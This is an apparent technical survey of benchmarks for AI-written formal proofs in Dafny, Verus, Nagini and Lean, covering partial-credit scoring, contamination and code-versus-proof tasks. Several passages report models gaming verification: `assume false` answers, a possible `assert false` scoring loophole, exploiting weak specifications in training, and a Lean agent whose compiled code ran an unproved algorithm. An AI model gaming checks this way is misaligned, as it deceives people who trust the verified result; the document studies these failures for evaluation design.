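The software discards probes that already hold in the base program because they earn no credit. This removes about two-thirds of the reference annotations in DafnyBench and leaves most of its tasks with no probes. For those tasks, partial credit depends only on the obligations that the base program leaves unproved.

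#### A worked example

In one logged task, a method decides whether `key` occurs exactly once in an array. It loops through the array with the index `i` and adds one to `keyCount` at each occurrence of `key`. After each element, it sets the answer `b` to true if `keyCount` is 1 and to false otherwise.

The log records only the total scores, but they are consistent with one postcondition and two probes in the invariant category, which would give a total weight of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

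The model's first answer correctly related `keyCount` to the elements already examined, but included no invariant about `b` and wrongly claimed that `keyCount` never exceeds 1. The postcondition failed, and apparently so did one of the two probes:

Ω = (0.5 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.33

In its second answer, the model removed the false claim and added the invariant `b == (keyCount == 1)`. Both probes now passed, but the postcondition still failed, so Ω rose to 0.67 (1/1.5).

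The third answer asserted after the loop that `keyCount` was the number of occurrences in the whole array. Dafny could not prove this assertion, but assumed it afterwards and then proved the postcondition. Ω reached 1, although the program as a whole did not verify.

The fourth answer added the missing fact, that the first `i` elements are the whole array once the loop ends. The program verified and earned a bonus of 2, for a total of 3. DafnyPro supplies the same kind of fact as a hint, and Banerjee and colleagues illustrate it with the same method. Pass-or-fail scoring would have given each of the first three answers zero.

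#### Penalties

The obligation ratio alone would reward cheating, because a program that begins with `assume false` satisfies every obligation. The full score therefore includes penalties as well as the bonus:

score = Ω − 1 (if the audit fails) − 3 (if the answer adds an unproved assumption) + 2 (if it verifies and passes the audit)

An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1, and an honest complete proof scores between 2 and 3. An answer that changes the code or specification scores between −1 and 0, even if it verifies. An answer that adds an unproved assumption scores at most −2, below the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

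The earlier log about collecting even numbers includes most of these cases:

| Answer | Ω | Verifier | Audit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop | 1.0 | rejects | rejects | 0.0 |
| Original code, one invariant missing | 0.6 | rejects | accepts | 0.6 |
| Empty program | 0.4 | accepts | rejects | −0.6 |
| Original code, complete proof | 1.0 | accepts | accepts | 3.0 |

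The unfinished proof scores 1.2 points more than the empty program here, but a grader that relied only on the verifier would have ranked the empty program higher.

The scheme may have a loophole, because the failed assertion in the third answer of the worked example did not reduce Ω. A model might write `assert false` at the start of a method, which would fail but satisfy every later obligation. Under the published formula, this would earn up to 1 point, as much as the best genuine partial proof. It would not earn the bonus, because the program would not verify.

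#### Whether partial credit helped

In annotation repair on DafnyBench, a graded reward was only slightly better than a pass-or-fail reward. Ma and colleagues trained the same 35-billion-parameter model with each. The pass-or-fail version solved 75.2% of the 129 held-out programs and the graded version solved 76.7%, a difference of two programs. Before this training, the model already solved 67.4%, so even pass-or-fail training had plenty of successes to learn from.

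Both trained scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the team tested the model on the held-out programs every five training steps and reported the best result. This favours versions that happened to do well on those programs. The Claude scores were not selected this way, so the Claude models' true lead over the trained model may be larger than the measured 14 points for Sonnet 4.6 and almost 19 for Opus 4.7.

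Partial credit should help more when complete proofs are rare. On SWE-Proof, the untrained model solved 3.1% of annotation-repair tasks, and training with the graded reward raised this to 68.8%. Ma and colleagues report no comparison with a pass-or-fail reward, so how much partial credit contributed is unknown. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 58 held-out tasks that the paper describes, but they would fit 1 and 22 successes out of 32.

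## Whether models recall published annotations

A model can solve a proof-only task by working out the missing annotations or by recalling them. DafnyBench and Verus-Bench are public, as are most of the programs they came from, so a model's training data may include the reference proofs, a problem known as contamination.

The acceptance rule cannot detect recall. If a model was trained on `Find` and reproduces its two invariants from memory, the answer still meets all four of the rule's conditions. That is enough for somebody who only needs `Find` verified. But people also use benchmark scores to predict how a model will do on programs without published proofs, and recall makes that prediction too optimistic.

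Let r be the share of programs for which a model recalls a working proof, and p its success rate on the rest. Its score s is then:

s = r + (1 − r)p

Suppose a model scores 95% and every proof it recalls passes. Its success rate on the proofs it doesn't recall is then 95% if it recalls none, 90% if it recalls half, and 50% if it recalls nine-tenths. The score alone doesn't show which case applies.

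Recall is also a matter of degree. At one extreme, a model reproduces a file word for word, which helps only with that file. A model might also recall the idea of a particular proof but word it differently. At the other extreme, it has learned the usual invariants for a binary search, which help with any binary search, and most people would count that as skill.

Proof-only tasks make recall easy to trigger, because the prompt is the published file with a few lines missing. In DafnyBench, the deleted annotations average about 14% of a program's text, and the model sees the rest in its original order. An end-to-end task also removes the method bodies, which leaves less text to trigger recall.

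### What models could have seen

DafnyBench's GitHub programs were all public before 2024. Loughridge and colleagues warn that contamination could inflate some models' scores. They list the source repositories and ask people not to test models trained on them, but outsiders usually cannot check what a commercial model was trained on.

When DafnyBench was published in 2024, it became a second possible source of the annotations in training data. Each row of the dataset contains the complete program and a version with its annotations removed, so training on it would expose a model to the task and the answer together. Faria and colleagues give training cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and October 2025 for GPT-5.2, both after the benchmark's release.

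Verus-Bench was less exposed at first because few public projects used Verus, so GPT-4o probably had few Verus proofs to recall. However, 89 of the 150 tasks come from two collections that *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes as translations of Dafny benchmarks. Invariants change little in translation (`0 <= i <= a.Length` in Dafny becomes `0 <= i <= a.len()` in Verus), so a model could recall a Dafny proof and adapt the syntax. The models tested in 2026 may also have seen Verus-Bench itself. Some of the rise from GPT-4o's 45% to Claude Opus 5's 99.3% could come from this exposure.

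### Tests on Dafny programs

No published study appears to have altered DafnyBench or Verus-Bench programs so that a memorised proof would no longer fit, and compared the scores. The nearest evidence is three checks that Faria and colleagues made on their own collection of 110 Dafny programs. The models they tested write the specifications as well as the proof annotations, so the results apply only loosely to proof-only tasks.

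Faria and colleagues first compared GPT-5.2 with an old version of GPT-4, whose training data ends in September 2021, before the source repositories existed. With five independent attempts and no extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 solved 40 programs (36.4%) and GPT-4 solved 32 (29.1%). They conclude that contamination is probably low, because this gap is similar to the gap on LiveBench, a benchmark designed to resist contamination.

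This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the gap grows to 35.5 points when the models get error messages and ten attempts, which Faria and colleagues attribute to older models' difficulty in using feedback. Second, 85 of the 110 programs are refined versions of the Python exercises that GPT-4 helped translate into Dafny. GPT-4 may do unusually well on programs it helped write, which would narrow the gap even if GPT-5.2 benefited from recall.

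For the second check, the team wrote ten new programs. A statistical model predicted success from the length of the code, the number of annotation lines, the number of proof helpers (such as assertions and lemmas) and the language model used. Adding where each program came from did not improve the predictions (p = 0.67), so the new programs were not measurably harder once the team had allowed for complexity. But ten programs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The analysis also pooled the newer models with GPT-4, which could not have seen any of the repositories. A more sensitive test would be to check whether the newer models' lead over GPT-4 shrinks on the ten new programs.

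For the third check, Faria and colleagues compared the generated preconditions and postconditions with the human versions. Of the 110, 12 were textually identical and another 11 differed only in names. The team found no evidence of copying, but the comparison did not cover invariants, which the model has to write in a proof-only task.

Matching the published text would be weak evidence that a model recalled an invariant. Both invariants of `Find` repeat its postconditions almost word for word, so a model could write them exactly as published without having seen them. Sometimes the prompt also contains most of the answer. One DafnyBench task, which looks for two numbers with a given sum, still has a comment containing the author's failed attempt at an invariant. The attempt differs from the working version only in having `k < |nums|` instead of `k <= |nums|`.

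The effect of error messages is better evidence that models do more than recall published annotations. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51.8% of Faria and colleagues' programs with five independent attempts, but 90.0% when it saw the verifier's errors between attempts. A model that had memorised a complete answer would not need the errors. However, the team added test assertions to these programs, so some of the required annotations were never published.

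*Learning from Mutants* (King and Koutavas, 2026) reports tests of two small models on 472 DafnyBench programs with only the loop invariants removed. Gemma-4-E4B solved 8.1% at the first attempt and Qwen3.5-4B solved 9.3%. King and Koutavas argue that memorisation is unlikely to explain their results because these scores are so low. That is reasonable for these two models, but larger models can store much more text. The prompt was also poorly suited to triggering recall, because the models had to return a structured list of invariants instead of completing the file.

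Allowing Gemma to reason before answering raised its score from 8.1% to 26.7%, so it can find many invariants that it does not produce immediately. Fine-tuning it on other programs raised its score without reasoning from 8.1% to 50.8%. The scores do not show whether fine-tuning taught the model to find invariants or made knowledge from earlier training easier to use.

### Tests that change or hide the text

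Researchers have tested for recall more directly on other benchmarks. *Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models* (2024) describes a tool that generates specifications and invariants. The team took 100 programs from three older verification benchmarks, then renamed variables and rearranged branches without changing what the programs did. For example, they negated an `if` condition and swapped its two branches. The results stayed the same for 98% of the programs.

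This is good evidence against word-for-word recall. But a model that remembers an invariant can easily rename its variables, so the experiment does not rule out recall of the underlying proof. A stronger test would change the program enough that the published invariants no longer work. Here is a mirror image of `Find`, which searches from the right:

```
method FindLast(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
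  ensures -1 <= i < a.Length
  ensures 0 <= i ==> a[i] == x
  ensures forall k :: i < k < a.Length ==> a[k] != x
{
  i := a.Length - 1;
  while 0 <= i
  {
    if a[i] == x { return; }
    i := i - 1;
  }
}
```

The published invariants of `Find` fail for `FindLast`. The bound `0 <= i` is false after an unsuccessful search, when `i` is −1, and nothing is known on entry about the elements to the left of `i`. The correct invariants repeat the first and last postconditions of `FindLast`. Proving `FindLast` is about as hard as proving `Find`, so a model that could prove only `Find` would probably be relying on memory. The comparison is imperfect because right-to-left loops are less common, and models may have had less practice with them.

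Researchers can also test memory without asking for a proof. For *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking hardware designs, researchers hid two passages in each of 60 specifications and asked models to restore the exact wording. An agent running GPT-6 Astra recovered four of the 120 passages (3.3%). DafnyBench's users could do the same with deleted invariants, but they would need unpublished programs for comparison, since a model can guess a common invariant such as `0 <= i <= a.Length` exactly.

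### Comparing new tasks with published ones

If recall inflates a score, a model should do worse on tasks whose solutions have never been public. Strelbytska and colleagues provide such a comparison with *TLA-Verus*. Its Verus translations did not exist before their project, so no model could have trained on the proofs. They also excluded specifications from TLA+ tutorials and benchmark repositories, which models had probably seen.

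Nine of the eleven models score lower on the conventional translation than on Verus-Bench. DeepSeek-R1 drops by 57 points and Grok-4.3 by 34. Grok-4.5 and Qwen3.8-flash drop by under one point, which is less than a single task is worth. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro, score slightly higher on the new tasks.

The drops are weak evidence of recall because the new tasks also require a different kind of reasoning and are roughly 80 times as long (27 to 39 times without the text that every file shares).

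The second translation shows how much these other differences matter. It states the same 40 theorems and its proofs are equally new, but only six of the eleven models score lower on it than on Verus-Bench. GLM-5.2, for example, is six points below its Verus-Bench score on the conventional translation and one point above it on the agent's. Recall of Verus-Bench cannot explain that change, because both comparisons use the same Verus-Bench score.

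The strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro, solved all 40 new tasks, so they can write substantial Verus proofs that they have never seen. They may still have recalled some Verus-Bench proofs, but they probably didn't need to. Claude Opus 5 may have had an advantage on the new tasks because Strelbytska and colleagues chose ones that another Opus system had already proved.

Models scored much lower on a second set of new proofs. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) adds Verus specifications and proofs to 1,006 programming problems from the competition sites LeetCode and Codeforces. The proofs are new, although models are familiar with the problems. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the problem description 97.5% of the time, but it supplied a working proof for only 13.8% of problems when given the code and specification. No other model did better on the proofs.

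Several factors besides the removal of recall affect the 13.8% score, so it should not be read as a proof-only score with just the recall removed. Each model had one attempt and no verifier feedback, and syntax errors were the largest cause of failure. The reference proofs are long, with a median of 77 lines for the LeetCode problems. Changing the code or specification caused 36% of GPT-5.5's failures, or about 31% of all its attempts. On 200 of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 10.0% with one attempt and 21.5% with ten.

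The gap between code and proofs shows that knowing an algorithm is not enough to prove it correct. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark in Lean, reports a similar gap and draws the same conclusion. It also reports that a search of The Stack, a collection of about 550 million code files from GitHub, found no matches for the benchmark's reference solutions. The same search would be less useful for DafnyBench because most of its programs come from GitHub. Matches would confirm only that the files were available, not that models had used them to solve the tasks.

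### MinHash and near-duplicate programs

Researchers who train their own models can at least keep the test programs out of the training set. They have to remove near-copies as well as exact ones, because programmers often copy a file and change a few lines. DafnyBench therefore used MinHash, a quick method for finding similar files.

MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two files. Each file is treated as a set of short sequences of consecutive tokens, such as names and symbols. If A and B are the two sets, their similarity is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either:

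J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing DafnyBench's original 15,000 files directly would involve about 112 million pairs of sets. MinHash instead applies a hash function, which turns each sequence into a number, and keeps only the smallest number for each file. The smallest number across both files is equally likely to come from any sequence in A ∪ B. The two files have the same minimum only if that sequence is in both, which happens with probability J (ignoring the rare case of two sequences with the same hash). Repeating this with many hash functions gives each file a short list of numbers, and the share of positions where two lists agree estimates J.

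This measure depends on wording, so it can miss copies with renamed variables. For example, the lines `i := i + 1;` and `j := j + 1;` each contain four sequences of three tokens. They share only one of the seven distinct sequences, `+ 1 ;`, so their similarity is 1/7, or about 0.14. With sequences of five tokens, their similarity would be zero.

King and Koutavas compared their training programs with DafnyBench using five-token sequences, leaving out comments and loop invariants. The highest similarity they found was 0.12. That rules out near-identical files, but a training program that uses the same algorithm as a benchmark program with different names could still score low.

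Removing duplicates from a benchmark does not remove them from a model's training data. The copies removed from DafnyBench are still on GitHub, so a program that remains in the benchmark may appear several times in the training data, which makes it easier to memorise.

### Separating training programs from test programs

Ma and colleagues split DafnyBench by program, keeping near-duplicates together in either the training set or the test set. They also keep together the annotation-repair and code-generation tasks made from the same program, because a model could otherwise train on writing a program's proof in one task and be tested on the same program in the other. They split SWE-Proof by repository, dividing only the largest one between the two sets.

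One of their experiments suggests that few held-out DafnyBench programs have close copies in the training set. They trained the 35-billion-parameter model to imitate the training set's reference proofs, and its score on the held-out annotation-repair tasks fell from 67.4% to 60.9%. If there were many close copies, memorising the reference proofs would probably have raised the score. Reinforcement learning on DafnyBench also improved the model's score on a separate Dafny benchmark from 54.5% to 70.0%, so it learned more than the particular programs it had practised on.

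But a split controls only the training that the researchers do themselves. The Qwen models' earlier general training may have included the held-out programs, and so may the training of the Claude models that Ma and colleagues tested on those programs.

Splitting one benchmark into training and test sets also does not prevent overlap with another benchmark. Banerjee and colleagues list Clover and the translated Python exercises as separate benchmarks alongside DafnyBench, but a model trained on DafnyBench would have seen most of the answers to both.

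To reduce the chance of recall, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) takes many of its test programs from work published after June 2024, the training cutoff of the model it uses, and translates older programs into another language. Newer programs are the stronger safeguard, provided they are not rewritten versions of older ones. Translation makes word-for-word recall harder but does not change the idea behind the proof.

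New tasks offer the best protection, but only until their solutions become public and enter the training data of later models. Builders could keep the reference proofs private or regularly replace old tasks with new ones. Future benchmarks could draw on the thousands of agent-made *TLA-Verus* translations that Strelbytska and colleagues did not try to prove. But some of those theorems may be false, so a model might fail because no proof exists.

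## The same programs with and without the code supplied

Proof-only and end-to-end scores usually come from different programs, so a gap between them may mean only that one set of programs was harder. Ma and colleagues avoid most of this problem by making both kinds of task from the same verified programs. In annotation repair the model is given the code, and in code generation it writes the code itself.

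### How the two task sets differ

Deleting only the proof annotations from DafnyBench gives 782 annotation-repair tasks. For code generation, Ma and colleagues also deleted the body of every method, function, constructor and lemma. They then dropped 25 programs that had nothing left to write and seven that still contained a way to skip the proof, leaving 750 tasks. The model receives a median of 31 lines per task in annotation repair and 16 in code generation.

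The SWE-Proof sets differ more. The code generation set uses all 500 programs, but the repair set uses only the 257 that have annotations. A model that writes similar code for the other 243 may not need to write any proof.

Deleting code can go wrong, just as deleting annotations can. One logged code-generation task is a selection sort with a helper method that finds the smallest element. The helper's precondition contains empty braces, which stand for an empty collection. The deletion software apparently treated them as the method's body. It put the placeholder comment there and left the real body in place, including its invariants, so the model received a finished, proved version of a large part of the sort. Ma and colleagues do not report how many tasks have this fault.

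### Scores on both tasks

The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved before and after training. The HumanEval suites contain short exercises that the model did not train on. The Claude models have one score per task because Ma and colleagues did not train them.

| Benchmark | Model | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Qwen3 1.7B | 10.5 → 22.6 | 13.9 → 27.0 |
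| DafnyBench | Qwen3 4B | 26.6 → 51.6 | 43.4 → 52.5 |
| DafnyBench | Qwen3 8B | 38.7 → 53.2 | 43.4 → 53.3 |
| DafnyBench | Qwen3 14B | 36.3 → 51.6 | 41.8 → 50.0 |
| DafnyBench | Qwen3.6 35B | 67.4 → 76.7 | 66.1 → 93.5 |
| DafnyBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| DafnyBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4 | 97.6 |
| SWE-Proof | Qwen3.6 35B | 3.1 → 68.8 | 56.3 → 100 |
| HumanEval-Dafny | Qwen3.6 35B | 54.5 → 70.0 | 67.9 → 92.4 |
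| HumanEval-Nagini | Qwen3.6 35B | 23.1 → 36.4 | 40.7 → 54.4 |
| HumanEval-Verus | Qwen3.6 35B | 9.5 → 13.1 | 17.2 → 36.6 |

Before training, the 35-billion-parameter model did about equally well on both DafnyBench tasks. After training, it solved 34 more of the 124 programs in code generation, but only 12 more of the 129 in annotation repair. Much of this difference came from giving partial credit during training. In code generation, the model reached 93.5% with this graded reward, but only 71.0% with a pass-or-fail reward. In annotation repair, the choice of reward mattered little.

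The 100% score on SWE-Proof probably overstates how reliably the model handles the full held-out set of 109 code-generation tasks. The 56.3% score does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 109, but it fits 18 out of 32, and the annotation-repair scores also fit a set of 32. In a later experiment that started from the trained model, Ma and colleagues asked it to repair the real repository as well as write the verified program. At the start of that experiment, it verified only 76.1% of the 109 programs, though the extra work may explain some of the drop.

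### A frozen model that writes only proofs

The code-generation scores after training come from two models working together. Ma and colleagues train one model, which they call the proof specialist, on annotation repair and stop updating it. They then train a second model, the agent, to generate code with the specialist's help.

Whenever the agent submits a program, the specialist removes the proof annotations and writes its own. The software scores both versions and keeps the better score, so poor annotations from the specialist cannot lower it. The software also shows the specialist's version to the agent.

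With the specialist, the 35-billion-parameter model solved 93.5% of the DafnyBench code-generation tasks, compared with 88.7% for a model trained without it, a difference of six programs. On SWE-Proof the scores were 100% and 87.5%, a difference of four tasks if the test set had 32. These differences are small and come from single training runs, so chance may have contributed. The specialist also has to be competent to help. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with a specialist scored 27.0% and the one without scored 27.9%.

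Comparing the two versions of each program gives stronger evidence. Across 1,589 attempts at held-out DafnyBench tasks during training, the agent's own program verified 61.9% of the time. Counting the specialist's version too raised this to 72.3%, because in 165 attempts only the specialist's version verified. In the selection-sort task, for example, the specialist completed the proof by adding a single invariant, that every element already placed is no larger than any element still to be placed. The agent failed on the same task in the run without a specialist.

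In another log, the division of labour is less clean. The task is to find the first two positions in an array whose numbers add up to a target. The agent began with one index at each end of the array and moved them towards each other, which works only if the array is sorted. With `a` for the array and `t` for the target, the specialist's version replaced the loop test `i < j` with `i < a.Length - 1`, which is a change to executable code. The agent's next submission used the same test in a nested loop that checks every pair. The specialist then added termination measures and four invariants, shown here with the shorter names:

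```
i := 0;
while i < a.Length - 1
  invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length - 1      // i stays in range
  invariant forall p, q :: 0 <= p < i && p < q < a.Length ==>
    a[p] + a[q] != t                    // no pair starts before i
{
  j := i + 1;
  while j < a.Length
    invariant i + 1 <= j <= a.Length    // j stays to the right of i
    invariant forall q :: i < q < j ==>
      a[i] + a[q] != t                  // i pairs with nothing before j
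  {
    if a[i] + a[j] == t { return; }
    j := j + 1;
  }
  i := i + 1;
}
```

The specialist seems to have suggested part of the algorithm as well as the proof. The audit allows this because the implementation is part of the answer in code generation. Ma and colleagues report that the specialist almost never changed implementation statements, so its benefit came mostly from annotations.

These results suggest that proof writing is partly a separate skill. The specialist had practised only on existing code, yet it could finish proofs for code the agent had just written. But the agent trained without a specialist still solved 110 of the 124 tasks, so it had learned to write most of the proofs itself.

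The trained model and its specialist solved 116 of the code-generation tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 115, but in annotation repair the trained model solved 99 of 129 and Sonnet solved 117. Ma and colleagues conclude that their model's remaining weakness is in proofs. The comparison is not fair, because the trained model had practised on DafnyBench and Sonnet had no specialist, but it still shows that models with nearly equal end-to-end scores can differ widely in how well they prove code that somebody else wrote.

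### Whether writing the code makes the proof easier

Code generation has the higher score in 18 of the 20 comparisons in the table, although Ma and colleagues describe it as the harder task because it requires programming as well as proof writing. One possible reason, which the data only partly support, is that a model writing its own code can choose an algorithm that is easy to prove correct, such as a linear search in place of `BinarySearch`.

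Easy programs explain most of the gap before training, but apparently not all of it. The held-out SWE-Proof set has 109 code-generation tasks and 58 annotation-repair tasks, which leaves 51 programs that Nagini can prove without annotations. If the untrained model's test had the same mix and it solved all 51, it would still have had to solve about 18% of the harder programs to reach 56.3% overall. With the code supplied, it solved 3.1% of them.

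DafnyBench allows a fairer comparison because both task sets include the easy programs. Here the specialist complicates matters. Without its help, the trained 35-billion-parameter model still scored 12 points higher in code generation than in annotation repair. The advantage disappears for most of the smaller models:

| Trained model | Annotation repair | Code generation without the specialist |
|---|---|---|
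| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The scores before training are also inconclusive, because the specialist was already trained when code-generation training began and may have helped the untrained agents too. For the Claude models, which had no training on these tasks, the two scores differ by only about two points.

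Weak specifications could also make code generation easier, because a trivial body may satisfy them. Ma and colleagues do not report how often their models wrote trivial bodies or simplified an algorithm. They give only total scores, although their split keeps both tasks from each DafnyBench program in the same set. Results for each program would show which programs a model could prove only with its own code.

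A more direct experiment would be to delete the annotations from the verified programs that a model wrote in code generation, then use those programs as proof-only tasks alongside the originals. If other models proved the model-written versions more often, the difference would be due to the code itself.

### Whole repositories

Ye and colleagues publish paired results for the 43 Lean repositories in *Vero*. Each agent attempted each repository twice, once with the reference code supplied and once writing its own, with 90 minutes per attempt. A repository counts as complete only if the agent proves every specification in it.

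| Agent | Repositories completed, code supplied | Repositories completed, own code | Specifications proved, code supplied | Specifications proved, own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 25 | 27 | 2,320 | 2,362 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 8 | 1,970 | 1,610 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 6 | 2 | 1,629 | 1,759 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 1,237 | 1,270 |

The four agents and 43 repositories make 172 pairs of runs. In 26 pairs, the agent completed the repository both with and without the supplied code. It succeeded only with its own code in 13 pairs and only with the supplied code in 17. In the other 116, it failed both ways. Neither format is easier overall. The Hungarian algorithm in `munkres` was far easier for agents to replace than to prove, but elsewhere having to write the code hurt them more than it helped.

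Much of that drop had little to do with proof. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 360 fewer specifications when it wrote the code, and it never attempted 1,074 of the 1,095 it left unproved. After half an hour, it had written a median of only 195 lines of proof. On `huffman`, it proved 116 of 127 specifications for the supplied code and none for its own, because it had left three functions empty and *Vero* gives no credit for a repository that does not compile. An end-to-end score for a repository therefore also depends on how well an agent manages its time and keeps many files working together.

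### Specifications taken from VERINA

VERINA, which tests code writing and proof writing separately in Lean, found that models are much better at writing code. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), in which Bursuc and colleagues re-evaluated DafnyBench, includes end-to-end versions of 157 VERINA tasks in Dafny and Verus.

The ranking of models changes with the task. GPT-5 had the lowest of the seven individual DafnyBench scores, 72.0%, but the highest of the nine scores for writing verified Dafny code from VERINA specifications, 76.4%. Claude Opus led on DafnyBench with 89.2% and came third on the VERINA tasks with 73.2%. The two sets contain different programs, and the results table lists fewer than 782 DafnyBench tasks for some models, including 768 for GPT-5. The reversal therefore only weakly suggests that some models are better at proving supplied code and others at writing verified code.

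Changing the language has a larger effect. On the VERINA tasks, GPT-5's score falls from 76.4% in Dafny to 30.7% in Verus, and the share of tasks solved by at least one model falls from 87.3% to 46.8%. A model's end-to-end score in one verification language is therefore a poor guide to its score in another, even on tasks from the same source.

### What proof-only scores leave untested

A proof-only task never requires a model to choose an algorithm. In the task of finding two numbers with a given sum, the agent first chose an algorithm that could not work on an unsorted array. It could not have made that mistake if it had been given the finished nested loop.

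The format also doesn't test whether a model can write code with the proof in mind. Even strong agents seem to be weak at this. On the `galoistools` repository, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own function for removing leading zeros from a polynomial, and its proofs then needed a lemma that this function gives the same result as a reference definition. The agent attempted the lemma in 16 separate scratch files, although rewriting the function to match the reference definition would have made the lemma trivial. Ye and colleagues found that agents generally settled on their code early and spent the remaining time on proofs, even when they were stuck.

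These benchmarks also do not test whether a model can recognise wrong code, because their builders select programs that verify. *Vero* shows one way to test this, since its software accepts ordinary proofs and also machine-checked proofs that the reference code violates the specifications. Ye and colleagues used this feature while preparing the benchmark and found 38 faulty specifications in nine repositories. In two of the 38 cases, the fault was a mismatch in the reference code. They repaired everything they found before the evaluation, so *Vero*'s scores do not measure this ability. A Dafny benchmark could measure it by including some broken programs and giving credit for an input on which the code violates its postcondition.

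Neither format tests whether a model can write the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* treats specification writing as a separate bottleneck from proof writing, since a proof is of little use if the specification misses the bug. In its example from mathematics, a team of experts needed a month just to state one theorem in Lean. A user who has only an informal description of a program must write the specification before either kind of task can begin.

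### What end-to-end scores leave untested

An end-to-end score does not show whether a model can prove a user's existing algorithm correct. For example, the agents that completed `munkres` with an exhaustive search could not prove that the supplied Hungarian algorithm finds an optimal assignment.

The score also depends heavily on the quality of the specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes training a model to write verified Dafny programs for programming problems. Its success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the apparent progress came from exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. With the weak tasks removed and the training changed to allow several attempts, the rate rose from 9.7% to only 31.1%. In a proof-only task, a weak specification may still make the proof easy, but the model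 cannot replace the program with a trivial one.

Some specifications have the opposite fault and allow no program. One DafnyBench file declares a method `q` that must return a whole number whose square lies strictly between `x` and `y`, provided that `y` exceeds `x` by more than 2. No such square lies between 4 and 8, so no implementation can satisfy this contract. The file is a teaching example in which `q` has no body, so Dafny assumes the contract and can prove that 1 equals 2. In code generation, the 35-billion-parameter model had to write a body for `q`. It correctly concluded that none could exist, then submitted `assume false`. The audit rightly rejected this answer, but the task offered no way to report the impossible contract.

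Letting models write the code also creates new ways to cheat. Lean allows a programmer to define a function as "a value with this property" without saying how to compute it. On `dijkstar`, a library for finding shortest paths, an agent defined the cost of the best path this way, which made its optimality proofs trivial. It then used an attribute to make the compiled program run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm that it had proved nothing about. The program gave the same results as the reference code on 20,440 generated graphs, so testing would not have exposed the trick. The *Vero* grader now rejects that attribute in agent-written code. If the code had been supplied and could not be changed, the agent could not have submitted such a definition.

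The verified program may not be the one people use. In SWE-Proof, the model proves a separate Nagini program that describes how the repaired software should behave. When Ma and colleagues also asked for a repair to the repository itself, the final evaluation verified 95 of the 109 Nagini programs, but only 79 repairs passed the project's tests. So in at least 16 cases, the model proved the Nagini program but failed to repair the software.

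### Choosing between the formats

Proof-only tasks are the better measure for a team that wants to verify code it already runs. The team may depend on that code's speed, memory use or compatibility with other software, which the specification may not cover. The strongest objection is that benchmark code always has a known proof, whereas the team's code may contain bugs or need changes before anyone can verify it.

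For new software, end-to-end tasks are closer to the real work, since a developer has no reason to prefer a complicated algorithm just because a benchmark uses it. But the proof only guarantees what the specification states, so if speed matters, somebody has to test for it or include it in the specification.

When a model fails an end-to-end task, the score alone does not show whether the code or the proof was at fault. Testing the model on the same programs with and without the code supplied helps separate these causes, if the benchmark reports results for each program. If a model can prove the supplied code correct but fails when it writes its own, it probably has trouble with the programming or with fitting the code and proof together. If it succeeds only with its own code, a reader should check which algorithm it chose and how much the specification requires.
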